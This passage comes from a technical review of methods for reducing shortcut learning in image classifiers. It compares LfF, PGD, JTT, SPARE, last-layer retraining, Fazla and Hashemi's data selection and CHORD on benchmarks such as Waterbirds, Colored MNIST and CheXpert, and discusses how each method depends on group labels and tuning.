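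Do and colleagues tested PGD independently on Corrupted CIFAR-10. PGD scored 2.9 points higher than LfF with 0.5% bias-conflicting images, but 6.0 points lower with 1% and 6.4 points lower with 5%. Most of the disagreement with the PGD paper is over LfF's accuracy. With 1% bias-conflicting images, LfF scored 33.3% in the PGD paper and 53.4% in Do and colleagues' test, while PGD's score rose by only five points. Both groups were promoting their own methods. How well researchers ran LfF evidently mattered more than the choice between LfF and PGD.

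Do and colleagues also found that multiplying an image's loss by a weight often works better than sampling the image more often, as PGD does, because frequent sampling makes the training data less varied. But fixed loss weights slowed training, since the common images had tiny weights and the network learned little from them. Do and colleagues therefore started with equal weights and gradually moved to the final ones.

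SPARE groups the images of each class into clusters by a network's outputs early in training, then draws images from small clusters more often, regardless of whether the network classified them correctly. A correctly classified image with unusual outputs can therefore be in a small cluster, whereas JTT would treat it as part of the majority. In Joshi and colleagues' tests with four classes, SPARE beat JTT by 4 to 6 points, but that benchmark shares authors with SPARE. In Alavi's tests on Spawrious with fixed settings, SPARE scored below both JTT and ERM.

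### Separate images for features and classifier

Finding the right images doesn't help much if the network has already memorised them. Nguyen and colleagues therefore split the training data in two. They train the whole network normally on the first part, then retrain only the last layer on the second part with group DRO. The first stage doesn't use the second part's images, so their features can't reflect memorised details. The last layer also has far fewer parameters than the whole network, so it is less likely to overfit to a small group.

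On Waterbirds, the second step used 30% of the training data. When group DRO trained the whole network, its worst-group accuracy on validation images became unstable after about 100 epochs, although its training accuracy stayed near 100%. The divided version didn't have this problem.

The method isn't a direct replacement for JTT because it doesn't infer any groups. It needs group labels for the second part of the data, with enough labeled images from every group. Dividing the data is also a drawback because each image can then help train either the features or the last layer, but not both. Kirichenko and colleagues developed a similar form of last-layer retraining at the same time.

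Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, describe how the memorisation happens. They trained a network for 500 epochs on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% bias-conflicting images. For about the first 60 epochs, the network learned features based on the type of damage. Once it classified nearly all the bias-aligned images correctly, it began to learn the bias-conflicting ones and eventually fitted them too, but its accuracy on new bias-conflicting images stayed low. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early features are hard to undo, particularly with so few bias-conflicting images to learn from.

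One remedy gives the network the shortcut directly. Before training, it assigns each shortcut value a fixed list of numbers, with the lists spaced as far apart as possible. During training, the last layer receives the list for the image's shortcut value along with the network's own features. Since the network no longer has to extract the shortcut, it can learn the real feature instead. At test time, zeros replace the list. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on two artificial and three real-world datasets, but the method needs a shortcut label for every training image, a requirement that LfF and JTT were designed to avoid.

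### Scoring the real feature and the shortcut separately

An image can be hard because its background is unusual or because the bird is difficult to recognise. A single loss mixes the two, so Fazla and Hashemi use a second model to measure them separately. They freeze the biased first model, which gives class *c* a probability *b_c(x)*, and train the second model with its scores *s_c(x)* adjusted as follows:

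$$\text{adjusted score}_c(x)=s_c(x)+\ln b_c(x)$$

Suppose there are two classes and the second model starts with equal scores for both. If the biased model gives an image's correct class 0.95, the adjusted prediction is also 0.95, so the second model learns almost nothing from that image. If the correct class gets 0.05, the gradient is 19 times as large. The second model therefore learns mainly from images that can't be classified correctly using the shortcut.

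Each image then gets two difficulty scores, which are its average loss over the first model's training and its average loss over the second's. For the 100 Waterbirds images with the highest scores from the second model, those scores had a cosine similarity of 0.918 to the scores from a model trained on birds alone.

The scores determine which images to keep:

1. Divide the images into two clusters by their losses under the first model. The cluster with high losses should contain the bias-conflicting images.
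2. Fill the new training set with images from that cluster, drawn at random if there are too many.
3. If there is room left, add images from the other cluster. For a small training set, draw them evenly across 50 levels of real-feature difficulty. For a large one, take the easiest.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on the result, with equal weight for each class.

In their main tests, Fazla and Hashemi kept 10% of the training images. The next table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs. Both ERM columns show results from training on all the images. For the second-to-last column, they used true group labels to keep the bias-conflicting images and filled the remaining places at random.

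| Dataset | Classes | ERM, balanced classes | ERM, balanced groups | 10% chosen with group labels | 10% chosen by the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 81.2% | 90.0% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 10 | 56.6% | 81.5% | 71.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 2 | 73.2% | 75.7% | 70.1% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B | 2 | 66.0% | 74.5% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

The method beats class-balanced ERM by 6 to 27 points without group labels. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, with indoor or outdoor surroundings as the shortcut. On Colored MNIST, where only 257 of about 52,800 images are bias-conflicting, the method also beats LfF (77.0%) and JTT (74.0%), but those two scores come from earlier papers.

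On UrbanCars-B, much of the gain comes from discarding images. With true group labels, training on 10% of the data scores 9.5 points higher than reweighting all of it, which fits the earlier finding that discarding can work where reweighting fails. Choosing the remaining images at random works as well on this dataset as choosing them by difficulty, so the second score adds no measurable benefit. The second score may help on Colored MNIST, but random selection had a standard deviation of almost 14 points there.

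The method aims to solve the problem of hard images but only partly does so. The second score affects which bias-aligned images enter the new training set, but the high-loss cluster enters first, without any check on how difficult the real features are. A mislabelled or blurred image that the first model gets wrong can therefore still take the place of a bias-conflicting one.

Several shortcuts at once could be a further obstacle. Fazla and Hashemi extend their theory to this case, where *β_c* is the strength of the real feature, *β_m* is the strength of shortcut *m*, and *α_m* is the share of training images in which that shortcut matches the class. An image's loss rises at the start of training only if:

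$$\sum_{m\ \text{misleads}}\beta_m(2\alpha_m-1)>\beta_c+\sum_{m\ \text{agrees}}\beta_m(2\alpha_m-1)$$

If an image has one misleading shortcut and one equally strong and reliable shortcut that agrees with the class, the two terms cancel, and the image's loss falls from the start, as it does for an ordinary image. In the original UrbanCars data, a first model of this kind might single out only the 20 images in which both shortcuts mislead. The experiments don't test this case because UrbanCars-B has only the background as a shortcut.

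### Second opinions from other networks

*Let Samples Speak* (2025) separates images by their distance from the centre of their class in the network's feature space. It assumes that images with the usual shortcut value lie close to the centre and those with a rare value lie further away. It uses this difference to estimate what each class would look like without the shortcut, learns one transformation that moves the images of every class towards their class's estimate, and updates the classifier. But an unusual pose can also place an image far from the centre.

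Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, therefore consult several other pretrained networks. Their method, CHORD, measures each image's position in the features *z* of each network:

$$d=\|z-\mu_{\text{own class}}\|^2-\min_{\text{other classes}}\|z-\mu_{\text{other}}\|^2$$

Here *μ* is the centre of a class. If *d* is positive, the image is closer to another class than to its own, and CHORD treats it as an outlier.

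CHORD then tests each network's list of outliers in the features of the classifier it is trying to fix. For every class, it finds the midpoint between the average outlier and the average of the other images. It then rescales the features to move both groups towards the midpoint, using the same scaling for all classes. If a shortcut had pushed an outlier towards the wrong class, the rescaling should bring it back. CHORD gives extra weight only to outliers that return to their own class, and more if several networks list them. An image with a wrong label would probably not return, since its real features belong to another class. Finally, CHORD trains a new last layer on the rescaled features.

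The check seems to filter out bad suggestions. When Li, Liu and colleagues replaced one network's list with a random one on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 83.4% with the check and 77.1% without it. With that network's real list, the check made no difference. The other networks also helped, raising worst-group accuracy from 84.3% with the classifier's own features alone to 89.1% with features from all the networks.

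CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays, is probably their hardest image dataset. The task has two classes.

| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 31.2% | 89.8% |
| *Let Samples Speak* | 70.2% | 81.9% |
| CHORD | 71.4% | 81.6% |
| Group DRO | 74.5% | 78.9% |

CHORD more than doubles worst-group accuracy, but average accuracy falls by eight points, and its lead over the simpler method is only about one point. Its tests with more than two classes use text or speech, not images. On speech recordings of six emotions, it raises worst-group accuracy from 52.6% to 64.5% across 24 groups defined by emotion and the speaker's age.

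### Describing images in words

Li, Liu and colleagues used a vision-language model to caption CelebA faces, turned the captions into features with a language model, and used those features as one of CHORD's additional views. Worst-group accuracy rose by 1.5 points over the version that used only the classifier's own features. They used the captions only to divide the images, so nobody had to name a shortcut, but a user who suspected one could ask for captions that mention it.

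Alavi's PEEL, described earlier, goes further by using the descriptions to propose a name for the shortcut. A person can check a name more easily than a list of weights, but PEEL still depends on unreliable image edits.

### Labels, settings and independent tests

The table compares what four of the methods require in addition to class labels. The settings exclude ordinary ones such as the learning rate.

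| Method | Group labels for training | Main settings to choose | Most classes in image tests | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | None | GCE's *q*, form of the gradient length, length of both training runs | 10 | Mixed results from Do and colleagues |
| Nguyen and colleagues | For the second part of the data | Share of the data in each part | 2 | Similar finding by Kirichenko and colleagues |
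| Fazla and Hashemi | None | Share of images to keep, length of the first training run, number of difficulty levels, point at which to keep only easy images | 10 | None known |
| CHORD | None | Two constants, choice of other networks | 2 | None known |

Results from Fazla and Hashemi's method depend heavily on the share of images kept. On UrbanCars-B, worst-group accuracy fell from 84.3% with 10% of the images to 80.4% with 60% and 73.9% with 80%. Bias-conflicting images make up 5% of that dataset, so a perfect selection of 10% would be half bias-conflicting and half bias-aligned. Someone with a new dataset wouldn't know the bias-conflicting share. The best share to keep was 20% on Colored MNIST and 40% on MetaShift. The results seem less sensitive to the other settings, since changing the length of the first training run or the number of difficulty levels moved them by less than three points.

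Group information can also enter these methods indirectly. Fazla and Hashemi did no tuning, but took the learning rate and other training settings from earlier studies, some of which may have used group labels to choose them. After ordinary training, CHORD uses only the validation images, without their group labels. Its 93.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is therefore probably due in part to that dataset's evenly split validation images, which a new user wouldn't have.
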